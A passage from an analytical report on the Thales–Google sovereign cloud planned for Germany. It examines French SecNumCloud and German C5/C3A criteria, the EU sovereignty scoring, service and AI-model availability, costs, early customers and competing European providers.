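- A non-EU supplier, or a European one under non-EU ownership or control, must have no technical means of obtaining customers' data. The rule also protects logs, certificates and other technical records that contain information about customers.
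- Such a supplier must guarantee that the provider can keep the service running, either with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies. A supplier that holds the qualification itself is exempt.

Google's stake in S3NS, which Patience put at about 20%, is under the limit. The German company should comply easily, because Thales is to own all of it.

The rule on data is harder to satisfy, because a supplier's promise not to look at the data is not enough. ANSSI also requires providers to promise in their contracts not to disclose information about the service to third parties without the customer's written permission. S3NS should therefore need a hospital's consent before it sends Google a memory dump from the hospital's database. A SecNumCloud qualification would give German customers the same right.

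The fourth rule requires a provider to be able to keep its service running without its supplier. No other company could supply Google's proprietary software, so S3NS presumably had to show that its own staff could do this. The rule doesn't specify for how long.

Providers have to store data in the EU and administer the service from there. They may provide customer support from outside the EU if they document the tasks involved and supervise the access from inside the EU. Neither the company nor the data centre has to be French, so the German service is eligible, but it would have to offer an interface and first-line support in French.

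ANSSI itself sets out the standard's limits. Customers get contractual promises against access by the provider, but no strong technical guarantee. Using software to separate customers who share a machine is not equivalent to giving them separate machines. The qualification doesn't replace the legal requirements for health data or entitle a provider to hold classified defence information.

Some descriptions of SecNumCloud give the number of requirements as 276, others as about 1,200. There appears to be no public explanation for the difference. Judging by the standard's layout, the lower figure probably counts clauses, or something close to them, and the higher one counts every point an assessor has to check. ANSSI groups the requirements in lettered clauses, and one clause can contain several obligations. The ownership clause, for example, contains two shareholding limits, a ban on vetoes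 and a ban on appointing most of the board.

A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies that put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud to choose one that meets SecNumCloud's criteria, according to a written government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, *Choix d'un cloud souverain pour les entreprises publiques stratégiques*. The resulting market is still small. UGAP, a French public purchasing body, handled €84 million of cloud purchases in 2025, of which €22 million went to SecNumCloud services. The law does not bind German authorities, who could treat the qualification as evidence but have no duty to ask for it.

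### What ANSSI approved in December 2025

ANSSI decides whether to qualify a service after an evaluation. Its contract rules also require customers to let ANSSI audit the service later, and they provide for audits by a qualified security firm that the provider hires. Officials are much more closely involved than under either German catalogue.

ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025), a three-page document dated 17 December, approves the French service. The approval covers basic computing power and storage, platforms on which customers run their own applications, and tools for running containers, which are programs packaged with what they need to run. It doesn't cover finished software such as email, so a company that sells a patient-record system running on PREMI3NS can't claim the qualification for its own product.

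The approval lasts three years, until December 2028, as long as S3NS keeps the commitments it made in the qualification process. The annex on conditions of use only recommends that customers follow the advice at the end of the standard. According to that advice, customers should check that their contract specifies a qualified service, because a qualified provider may also sell unqualified ones. If the service loses its qualification, they can leave without a penalty.

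ANSSI also confirmed that the service offers protection from non-European law. This is a judgment about how the service is organised and doesn't bind a foreign court. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes a Canadian case in which a court ordered the Canadian subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce account data, although OVHcloud argued that the data was stored outside Canada and that the subsidiary couldn't access it.

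SecNumCloud's ownership limits would not have prevented that order, because it arose from where a European company did business, not who owned it. Thales's business in the United States puts it in a similar position. Customers of a qualified service can at least ask for the provider's assessment of the risks that non-EU law poses to their data, which the standard requires the provider to share.

### C5 as the German security baseline

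The BSI's older catalogue, C5, covers security but doesn't require European ownership, and an American hyperscaler's ordinary cloud can meet it. To prove compliance, a provider needs an attestation, a report in which an independent auditor describes the provider's security measures and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers the design of those measures on a particular date, while for a Type 2 report the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period.

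According to the BSI's *C5 introduction*, the agency neither chooses the auditors nor checks their reports. People often call such a service "C5-certified", which is misleading because it suggests that the BSI has approved it. Customers are supposed to obtain the report every year, read it, and decide whether the basic level of security is enough for them. A hospital that only asks whether a report exists could miss a failing that the auditor recorded in it.

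C5 can still be compulsory. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* describes it as a legal prerequisite for many providers, and German social law has applied it to health IT. Thales and Google want hospitals as customers, but a hospital that needs a Type 2 report may have to wait even after General Availability, because an auditor can't write one until the service has run long enough to test.

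The BSI replaced the 2020 version of the catalogue in April 2026. According to the accounting firm KPMG, C5:2026 has 168 criteria, up from 121. Encryption key management expanded the most, from two criteria to 14. The BSI also added criteria on patches, containers and confidential computing. Auditors must now explain in more detail how subcontractors are involved and how the provider dealt with any shortcomings.

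C5:2026 becomes compulsory for assessment periods from 1 June 2027, though providers can use it earlier. C3A presupposes C5:2026, so an attestation under the 2020 catalogue might satisfy some of the German service's customers next spring but wouldn't be a sufficient basis for C3A.

### What C3A would ask of the German service

C3A, which the BSI published on 27 April 2026, is about control. It takes six of its areas from the Commission's framework: strategy, law, data, operations, supply chain and technology. The BSI left out security, which C5 and other BSI publications cover, and environmental sustainability, which is outside its remit.

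Each area has basic criteria and additional, more demanding ones. Some criteria also come in an EU version and a stricter German version. Customers select the criteria that suit their risks, and an auditor can check whether a provider meets them. A provider that says it "meets C3A" therefore tells customers little unless it names the criteria, which Google Cloud did not do in the May release.

Under the EU version of the staff requirement, everyone with physical or logical access to the provider's systems must be an EU citizen living in the EU. According to heise online, the German version requires those EU citizens to live in Germany. A French engineer living in Berlin would qualify, but a German engineer who commutes from Strasbourg would not. The planned German workforce should be able to meet either version, but if a customer chose the German one, S3NS's engineers in France could not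 log in to help with a difficult repair. The provider must also block administrative access from outside the EU by technical means, according to Link11, a security company.

**Location.** C3A separates customers' own data from account data, data derived from their use of the service, and the provider's data. Customers must be able to check where the service stores and processes their data, and arc42 reports that further criteria define options for particular locations. The German region could offer storage in Germany alone. Customers who also wanted the promised backup in France would presumably need an EU-wide option.

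French ownership could be an obstacle under the BSI's criteria, which ScaleUp Technologies summarises as requiring effective control by European or German companies, depending on the version. Thales can meet the European version. If the German version does require a German owner, the new company cannot meet it, even if it employs Germans. Ruffner's phrase "full German control" would then be wrong by the BSI's criteria.

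For infrastructure and platforms, the provider must support encryption keys that customers manage outside its cloud, or an equivalent mechanism. An additional criterion extends this requirement to finished software. Customers must also be able to record and keep logs showing who accessed their data.

The catalogue includes an unusual provision for war. If Germany invokes the constitutional rules on a state of defence, a provider must be able to hand over operations to the federal authorities, including the necessary equipment and staff. The service would presumably need a plan for running without Thales as well as without Google. The catalogue's other continuity requirements, such as local copies of the source code and yearly disconnection tests, are at least as hard to meet.

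C3A isn't binding in itself, and private companies in Germany can ignore it. A law or a tender can make it binding, and Caspers of the BSI told heise online that it could become the benchmark for the federal administration. Federal agencies already have to follow the BSI's general security rules when they use outside cloud services, and C3A is meant to build on those rules.

### CISPE's objection to the rules on subcontractors

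CISPE accuses the BSI of leaving two large gaps in C3A. The provider must be under European control, but its subcontractors only need a registered main office in Germany or the EU, so an American company's Irish subsidiary could supply the machines. CISPE's second complaint, also reported by heise online, is that providers have to analyse the risk of foreign access once a year but don't have to address the risks they find.

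Summaries of the catalogue partly support CISPE. ScaleUp Technologies describes a legal check carried out at least once a year. The heise online account of the launch mentions criteria under which providers may not be subject to non-EU jurisdiction, but CISPE's complaint is about the companies behind the provider. None of the summaries mentions an ownership test for subcontractors, which is consistent with the complaint but doesn't prove it.

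Two of CISPE's related criticisms are weaker. CISPE claims that C3A considers only customer-generated data and leaves account information unprotected. The location criteria do cover account data, as arc42 shows, so this criticism applies at most to the yearly risk analysis. CISPE also complains about customers' freedom to leave, but it overlooks C5:2026, which every C3A provider must meet first and which contains the BSI's rules on moving to another provider.

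The BSI hasn't directly answered the point about subcontractors. Kranich's general defence of controlled dependence is a reasonable case for allowing American suppliers, but it doesn't explain why an EU office should be enough for a subcontractor that handles customers' data.

The gap may matter less for the Thales service than CISPE fears, because Google is supposed to supply software and not run the machines. SecNumCloud also closes the gap, since it covers who owns or controls a supplier. A customer that shares CISPE's concern could therefore require Thales to have both C3A and SecNumCloud, which Thales has said it wants.

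### The Commission's levels and scores

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) began as part of one tender for cloud services for EU institutions. It has no force outside a tender that adopts it, though the Commission invites other buyers to do so. The buyer grades a service on eight objectives, using a five-step scale called SEAL (Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level):

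- **SEAL-0:** non-EU companies have exclusive control, under non-EU law.
- **SEAL-1:** EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and non-EU companies still have exclusive control.
- **SEAL-2:** EU law is enforceable, but important dependencies remain and non-EU companies have indirect control.
- **SEAL-3:** Europeans have meaningful though not full influence, and non-EU companies have only marginal control.
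- **SEAL-4:** the EU has complete control, with no critical dependencies outside it.

Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a service's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any objective, so excellent data protection can't make up for weak control over technology. The buyer sets a minimum level and rejects every bid below it.

The buyer then compares the remaining bids with a separate score. For each objective, it divides the points a bidder earned by the points available and multiplies the result by a fixed weight. The eight results add up to a percentage. The weights below are the Commission's, but the provider and its results are invented:

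| Objective | Weight | Level reached | Share of points earned | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 12 |
| Legal | 10% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 8 |
| Data and AI | 10% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 8 |
| Operational | 15% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 12 |
| Supply chain | 20% | SEAL-3 | 50% | 10 |
| Technology | 15% | SEAL-2 | 40% | 6 |
| Security and compliance | 10% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 8 |
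| Environment | 5% | SEAL-3 | 80% | 4 |
| **Overall** | **100%** | **SEAL-2** | | **68%** |

This provider scores 68%, but its technology result limits its overall level to SEAL-2. Suppose a second invented provider reaches SEAL-3 in every objective but scores only 60%. A buyer that requires SEAL-3 must reject the first provider but can accept the second. If SEAL-2 is enough, the first has the better sovereignty score.

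The test exists largely because of laws like the CLOUD Act, yet it gives legal sovereignty a low weight. The Commission explains that the tender already contained other legal safeguards. A German authority that used the framework without those safeguards should probably change the weights.

The European Commission admits that the method relies on bidders' descriptions of themselves, which take the buyer a lot of work to check. Bidders answer 19 of the questionnaire's 43 questions separately for each technical layer, such as storage or networks, so that a foreign dependency is harder to hide. But no outside auditor has to confirm the answers. The Commission also admits that SEAL-4 is not relevant today, because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware.

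### Why S3NS reached only the second level

On 17 April 2026, the Commission chose four providers, which together can receive up to €180 million over six years, according to Help Net Security's *EU pushes for stronger cloud sovereignty, awards €180 million to four providers*. S3NS, Clarence and the French AI company Mistral took part as partners of the Belgian telecoms company Proximus. The Commission has not said how much of the money S3NS might get.

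The Proximus group reached SEAL-2, the minimum for the tender. The other three winners reached SEAL-3: Scaleway, the German provider STACKIT, and a group led by Post Telecom that includes OVHcloud. The European Commission noted in *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026) that these three develop their own technology, while the Proximus group uses Google's technology, operated by EU companies.

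The guidance's description of SEAL-2 closely fits S3NS. A SEAL-2 provider is autonomous in its organisation "but not in its technical choices". If it loses access to the underlying technology, the service continues without updates or security patches. It may need expertise from outside the EU, and it has limited exposure to measures such as export controls.

SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee that operations will continue. Europeans must have designed most of the provider's services, and most of its software must be open source, with Europeans as the main contributors. Google's proprietary platform could hardly meet the design and open-source conditions, whoever ran it. The German service would therefore probably get SEAL-2 as well, if a buyer applied the same criteria.

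This result gives some support to Lucas of Scaleway, who worries more about dependence on a supplier than about access to data. It doesn't contradict ANSSI's decision, because ANSSI mainly asked whether a European company controls the operation and keeps Google away from customers' data. The Commission's definition of SEAL-2 also includes protecting data without extra technical measures by the customer, but the Commission went further and asked who controls the technology.

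The level applies to the whole Proximus bid, and the announcement doesn't break it down by partner or objective, so another partner might have lowered the result. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, also warns in *Assessing Cloud Sovereignty* (2026) that grading technology this way may favour providers with entirely European technology. It wants buyers to give credit for technical and contractual safeguards and to reserve the highest levels for clearly defined security-critical uses. Bitkom's members include almost all of the large global technology companies, but its point is fair for a customer that cares about confidentiality and could tolerate a few weeks without updates.

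### What the German region holds, and why it must start again

No SecNumCloud qualification, C5 attestation, C3A audit or SEAL level for the German region had become public by early December 2026. In May, the partners had described only their aims, and the German standards were still a goal for the French region too.

The French qualification doesn't cover the German service, because ANSSI approved a specific service from one company. The German company will have its own staff, buildings and procedures, any of which could fail the tests that the French ones passed. The qualification also doesn't show that Google will be kept out in Germany, because that depends on how the German operator sets up its accounts and uses the Boundary Proxy.

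Some of the French work should still be useful. If both regions run the same software, ANSSI's reviewers won't have to learn it from the beginning, and Thales knows what they will ask for. S3NS qualified about four years after its agreement with Google. The German company should be quicker, though neither partner has given a date.

A SecNumCloud qualification also doesn't count as a C3A result, or vice versa, although ANSSI and the BSI promised in a joint statement to seek compatible criteria. Bitkom asks buyers and authorities to reuse trusted assessments in comparable situations, which would mean a company like Thales didn't have to prove the same thing twice. Until they do, a customer comparing services should ask for the certificate or audit report for the region it will use, and check the date and scope.

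### What the Cloud and AI Development Act might change

The Commission announced the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. *Making CADA Deliver* (2026), by the security industry association Eurosmart, explains that the act would create a Union Cloud Sovereignty Framework alongside a planned EU certificate for cloud security. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal, so its rules may change a good deal.

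The framework would have four levels. CISPE's *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* (2026) welcomes the definitions of the third level and above as strong, but complains that almost any vendor could meet the first two and says nobody should call those sovereign. The four levels differ from SEAL-1 to SEAL-4, so S3NS's SEAL-2 level doesn't show where S3NS would rank.

The German service's rank could depend on a clause about subcontractors. According to CISPE, the clause would let a European company that meets the criteria resell a foreign-controlled subcontractor's services at any of the top three levels, as long as the subcontractor has no direct access to sensitive data. CISPE calls this a way to "launder" foreign services and wants lawmakers to remove the clause. The Thales model looks much like this arrangement, though it is unclear whether Google would count as a subcontractor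 or just a software supplier. If the clause stays, a Google-based cloud might reach a level it was denied in the Commission's own tender. If lawmakers delete it and adopt strict rules on technology, the German service might be limited to the lower levels.

The Act could also reduce the need for providers to requalify in every country. CISPE reports that any member state could designate a provider as sovereign, but only the state where the provider has its European headquarters could enforce the rules. A German designation might help Thales sell the service to authorities elsewhere in the EU. But CISPE found it unclear whether auditors would examine companies or individual services. If they examined companies, Thales could get approval for its German operator without anyone checking each service a hospital uses.

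The proposal is milder for public buyers than European providers had hoped, because it would not require an authority to check whether a European alternative exists before choosing a foreign-controlled cloud. France is pressing for protection against foreign laws in a separate revision of the EU's cybersecurity rules. If France succeeds, part of what SecNumCloud now requires only in France could also apply to the German region.

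## What customers can run on it, and what else they could buy

The German service may lack a database or an AI model that a hospital needs, even if the hospital accepts everything Thales promises about control. Ordinary Google Cloud has more than 150 products, according to Google Cloud's *AI and Cloud Computing Services*. No public list of services for the German region has surfaced. The best guide is the catalogue for PREMI3NS, the French service that the German region is meant to copy.

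### The French catalogue as a guide

In March 2026, PREMI3NS customers could rent virtual machines, storage and private network connections, according to Patience. They could run containers on Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), keep databases in Cloud SQL and analyse large amounts of data in BigQuery. A hospital could build a patient-record system and a research database with these services.

S3NS expected ANSSI to qualify a second group of services by the middle of the year. The group included Cloud Run (which runs programs without the customer having to manage servers), Spanner and Bigtable (two databases for very large systems), and Secret Manager (which stores passwords and keys). Patience identifies about two dozen products across the two groups. Google may count its 150 differently, but the French catalogue is clearly much smaller.

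Some services also have fewer features than the originals. S3NS's *GKE in Cloud de Confiance versus Google Cloud*, documentation from late 2025, lists many gaps. Customers can use only Autopilot, the mode in which GKE chooses and manages the machines for them. They can't use Google's backup tool for GKE, its rules for limiting which containers can communicate, or Binary Authorization, which blocks programs that lack an approved signature. The last two omissions are surprising in a cloud that S3NS markets for its security, though customers may be able to get similar protection from other software.

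The database service has smaller gaps. According to S3NS's *Cloud SQL in Cloud de Confiance versus Google Cloud*, customers get no maintenance notifications, so a hospital would need another way to learn that its database was about to restart. The edition that S3NS sells also lacks a tool for finding slow queries.

The most awkward gap for the German project is disaster recovery. S3NS had only one region when it wrote the GKE documentation, and the service did not support failover to another region. A German region gives customers somewhere to recover, but the partners still have to supply the software features that move an application there, or leave customers to build their own.

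The French catalogue is probably a good guide to what German customers will eventually get, but not to when they will get it. S3NS plans 18 months ahead, revises the plan with Google every six months and adds services each quarter. In France, a new service has to wait for ANSSI's qualification. The German operator will have to train its own staff, but it could open a service before ANSSI has reviewed it, as long as it didn't present the service as qualified. Customers in the Preview should test the features their applications use, because a service with a familiar name may not include them.

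Moving should be fairly easy for an organisation that already uses Google Cloud. At the summit Patience attended, engineers from Alice & Bob, a French quantum computing company, said they had little trouble moving. Some scripts will need editing because parts of the S3NS platform use different internet addresses from Google's.

Leaving again could be harder. Many providers can run containers and standard databases, but BigQuery is Google's own product, and a hospital that built its reporting on it would have to rewrite much of that work. Techzine's *Red Hat OpenShift takes sovereign step to Google Cloud Dedicated* reports that Red Hat now supports OpenShift, its container platform, on Google Cloud Dedicated. Other clouds also run OpenShift, so applications built on it are easier to move, although the customer then depends on Red Hat, which is also American.

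### Which AI models can run inside

AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs). PREMI3NS, the French service, has Nvidia's H100, which customers must rent eight at a time. It doesn't offer Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Google Cloud advertises dedicated GPUs for training and running models on the Dedicated platform, but its product page doesn't list which ones Germany has. If the German region copies the French one exactly, its GPUs will be H100s.

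Customers can already run open models, whose parameters anyone can download, in containers on GKE. The machine's memory limits which models are practical. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a machine with eight of them has 640. A model stored at 8-bit precision needs about one gigabyte for every billion parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore takes up about 400 gigabytes, which leaves room for the data it has to keep in memory while answering. A model with a trillion parameters wouldn't fit unless the customer compressed it further or split it between two machines.

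A hospital that runs a model this way has to install and update it, and add capacity at busy times. S3NS planned to take over part of that work in the second half of 2026 by offering the core of Vertex AI, Google's managed AI platform. Customers would get a catalogue of open models and a service that runs them on request.

Gemini was not part of that plan. S3NS told Patience that it would come later. On 17 November 2026, Google announced that it would bring Gemini to the Dedicated platform (Fraga, 2026, *Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros*). According to a Taiwanese report on the announcement (葉, 2026, *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*), Google gave no launch date. Google also warned partners that Gemini would need separate approval in places with strict rules, such as France, and told them not to promise customers that existing qualifications would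 cover it.

In early December 2026, Gemini was available only outside the Thales platform. An application on the platform could presumably send questions over the internet to Gemini in Google's ordinary cloud. But if a doctor asked Gemini to summarise a patient's record, the record would be on machines that Google runs, and American authorities could order Google to hand it over. A hospital that bought the service to avoid this should block such connections.

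Approving Gemini may take a while, because S3NS can read the source code of Google's programs, but nobody can review a model's billions of weights in the same way. Reviewers could still inspect the software around the model and check that it can't send data out, which matters more for confidentiality. Germany has no approval step like ANSSI's, so German customers might get Gemini before French ones if Thales is willing to let the two regions differ while it seeks SecNumCloud for both.

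Google offers Gemini on other isolated systems. In April, Sambi (2026) announced in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a separate product line that customers can install in their own data centres. The air-gapped cloud that Germany's intelligence services are planning belongs to that line. News that Gemini works in an isolated Google cloud may therefore not apply to the Thales service.

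The French hardware is also ageing. In April, Google presented its eighth-generation TPUs, and it wants to be among the first to offer Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Was Google aus Next '26 und I/O '26 nach Frankfurt brachte* (2026). Rubin is two generations newer than the H100. A hospital transcribing doctors' dictation won't notice much difference, but a company that trains large models or serves thousands of users would pay more for the same work on the older chips.

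### What separation costs

Neither partner has published prices, and Google's product page refers customers to its sales staff. Dr. Web's *Thales + Google* (2026), an article on a German web design site, estimates that earlier European sovereign clouds cost 30 to 50% more than the standard version, but gives no source. The article also reports that customers in the Preview must commit to a minimum purchase, which would discourage smaller companies from trying the service.

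Some extra cost is unavoidable. An ordinary Google region shares engineers and software development with dozens of others, while the German operator needs its own on-call staff, security reviewers and spare machines, however few customers it has. The cost per customer should fall as more join, but until then the operator has to attract the first customers at the higher price or accept losses.

Customers could also pay more because the usual ways of saving money are missing. In ordinary Google Cloud, they can rent spare capacity cheaply if they accept that Google may take it back at short notice. They can also choose Arm processors, which Google says give twice the performance for the price of comparable conventional ones. The French version of GKE offered neither in late 2025. A customer that needs only one H100 also has to rent eight. Alice & Bob asked S3NS for smaller allocations and more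 detailed bills.

Prices may also rise after customers have moved to the service. Journal du Net's *Comparatif* (2026) reports a finding by Cigref, an association of IT heads at large French companies, that European customers locked into their suppliers had to accept regular price increases. The article gives a figure of 8.7% for the past three years but doesn't make clear whether this is a yearly rate. The Thales company could face such increases from Google and pass them on to its customers. A customer can protect itself with a price cap in its own contract, whatever the partners have agreed.

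### Who has actually bought it

The May announcement came with several cautious endorsements. In Google Cloud's release, Sebastian Angerstein of AOK Niedersachsen, a statutory health insurer, said that it was following the partnership "with great interest" and welcomed such solutions on the market. Christoph Böhm of Deutsche Börse, the stock exchange operator, said that offerings of this kind create opportunities to run regulated processes in the cloud. Rudolf Dück of the University Hospital Schleswig-Holstein was the warmest, calling such clouds a key building block for digital innovation in healthcare. None of the three mentioned a contract, a budget or a migration date.

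Bechtle and the consultancy Deloitte also praised the service, but they expect to earn money by selling it or helping customers use it. Melanie Schüle of Bechtle described it as an addition to a broad portfolio and stressed that her company advises customers without favouring any technology, so Bechtle could still recommend a rival service.

No signed German customer has surfaced since. That is understandable for a service still in Preview, because a hospital would have good reasons to wait for General Availability and a C5 report. But the partners hope for several hundred million euros in revenue within a few years, according to Alliancy's *Thales et Google Cloud étendent leur cloud « souverain » à l’Allemagne*. LeMagIT puts the revenue of Thales's entire German business at €670 million. Favourable quotations from a few well-known institutions are weak evidence that the partners will reach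 their revenue goal.

More evidence is available from France, though much of it comes from companies with a commercial interest. Alice & Bob, which handles sensitive government-related data, began evaluating S3NS in mid-2025. By March 2026, it was running four of its roughly 15 internal services in production on S3NS, and it planned to finish the move in early 2027. S3NS also confirmed that it had customers outside France.

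SAP, the German business software company, is adapting its main product for S3NS. SAP's head of sovereignty, Martin Mertz, told LeMagIT that demand was very strong and easily justified the investment. The investment is better evidence of demand than his statement. However, Thales, which controls the cloud operator, announced that it was the first strategic customer for the SAP offering. Thales is willing to rely on its own product, but its order doesn't show how many outside companies would choose it.

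LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) reported on 2 December that ServiceNow, which makes software for managing IT support and other office processes, was joining SAP and OpenText on S3NS. Thales will run the ServiceNow offering. Google's product page lists 13 software partners for the Dedicated platform, including Mistral AI, GitLab, Splunk and Tableau.

These firms could matter more to a German hospital than the number of services Google offers, since many hospitals buy applications and rarely build their own. Because the two regions are meant to be identical, a supplier that has adapted its product for France should need little extra work for Germany, and LeMagIT expects SAP to make a similar offer there. Several of the partners are American, and although running their software on Thales's machines can keep patients' data away from them, they could still stop supplying updates.

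### Six other clouds a German customer could choose

The main alternatives differ in who runs the cloud and who writes its software:

| Service | Owner and operator | Main technology |
|---|---|---|
| Thales service in Germany | Thales (France), through a German company | Google |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon (US), through European companies | Amazon |
| Delos Cloud | SAP (Germany) | Microsoft |
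| STACKIT | Schwarz Group (Germany), the retailer behind Lidl | Its own, with open-source software |
| T Cloud Public | Deutsche Telekom (Germany) | OpenStack, which is open source |
| IONOS | IONOS (Germany) | Its own, with open-source software |
| OVHcloud | OVHcloud (France) | Its own servers, mostly open-source software |

Delos is the closest equivalent to the Thales service, because both put a European operator in charge of an American company's software. An authority whose staff and applications depend on Microsoft will probably prefer Delos, and one whose developers already use Google Cloud will probably prefer Thales. Delos has a German owner, which could be decisive if a tender applies the strictest German version of C3A.

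Amazon's service is already running. It suits customers that use Amazon's technology and worry mainly about where their data is and whether the cloud can run without machines outside Europe. It does less for those worried about American law, because the operator has an American parent. LeMagIT notes that Amazon's sovereign offerings can't meet SecNumCloud's criteria for this reason, among others. A French state body with particularly sensitive data therefore couldn't use them, but a German one would have more freedom to choose.

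The four European providers have the advantage if a customer fears losing its supplier. In the Commission's tender, the bids from STACKIT and OVHcloud also reached a higher sovereignty level than the one that included S3NS. The providers' advantage is probably smaller than it was before November, when Google specified how long its platform could run on its own. According to 葉, Google's specifications allow a local operator to run a Dedicated cloud for up to 12 months without any connection to Google. Nobody has published a test of that length, and the figure doesn't show how secure the software would be by the end. Neufurth of IONOS put public-sector migrations at 12 to 24 months, so a slow customer might not finish moving in time.

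Many ordinary uses don't require Google's technology. If a hospital's systems consist of virtual machines, containers and standard databases, any of the four European providers could probably host them, and the hosting wouldn't depend on a licence from Google. The Thales service makes more sense for an organisation that relies on BigQuery, has staff trained on Google Cloud, or wants to use the same tools for sensitive and ordinary work. OVHcloud and T Cloud also make sense as its second supplier, at least for backups that it encrypts itself.

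AI used to be the clearest reason to choose Thales, but the case is now less clear. In March, Patience wrote that OVHcloud and Scaleway had no managed AI platform comparable to Vertex AI at the SecNumCloud level. This gave S3NS an opportunity, if it could deliver on its plan. By November, Octave Klaba of OVHcloud was saying that the company's GPU shortage was over. OVHcloud's *Sovereign AI* (2026) promises up to 60,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors or 35,000 Rubins for economically viable projects, and introduces services for running AI agents and searching company documents.

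These are a vendor's figures for capacity it could supply, not for machines in use by customers. A hospital that needs SecNumCloud would also have to check that the AI services are qualified. But a German customer that just wants to run an open model under European control may find newer processors at OVHcloud than on a copy of PREMI3NS. Gemini would give the Thales service something that European providers can't match, and Patience expects it to be the deciding factor for organisations that need the most capable models. But Gemini on the service has been announced without a date, so for now those organisations would be buying without knowing when they could use it.

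### What buyers have done so far

Cigref estimated in April 2025 that 83% of Europe's annual spending on business software and cloud services goes to American companies. That figure includes software such as office programs, so it doesn't measure cloud market share, but it is consistent with Lescop's estimate that European providers have 15% of the cloud market.

Public orders for sovereign clouds are growing from a low base. The Commission's award of up to €180 million over six years is at most €30 million a year, about 0.3% of the €10 billion that Klaba thinks European governments and the Commission spend annually with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. SecNumCloud services made up about a quarter of UGAP's cloud purchases in 2025, but some French state bodies have to use them, so the share is a poor guide to what German authorities would choose freely.

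The largest recent German plan, a cloud for the intelligence services, favours Google. It would cost at least €500 million, nearly three times the Commission's maximum. Because it would use the air-gapped product, it is not an order for Thales and doesn't show that the Dedicated model is selling. But it suggests that some of the German state's most cautious customers will accept Google's software if they can isolate it. A ministry with less sensitive work might likewise accept the Thales service, or send work that doesn't need Google's technology to STACKIT or IONOS.
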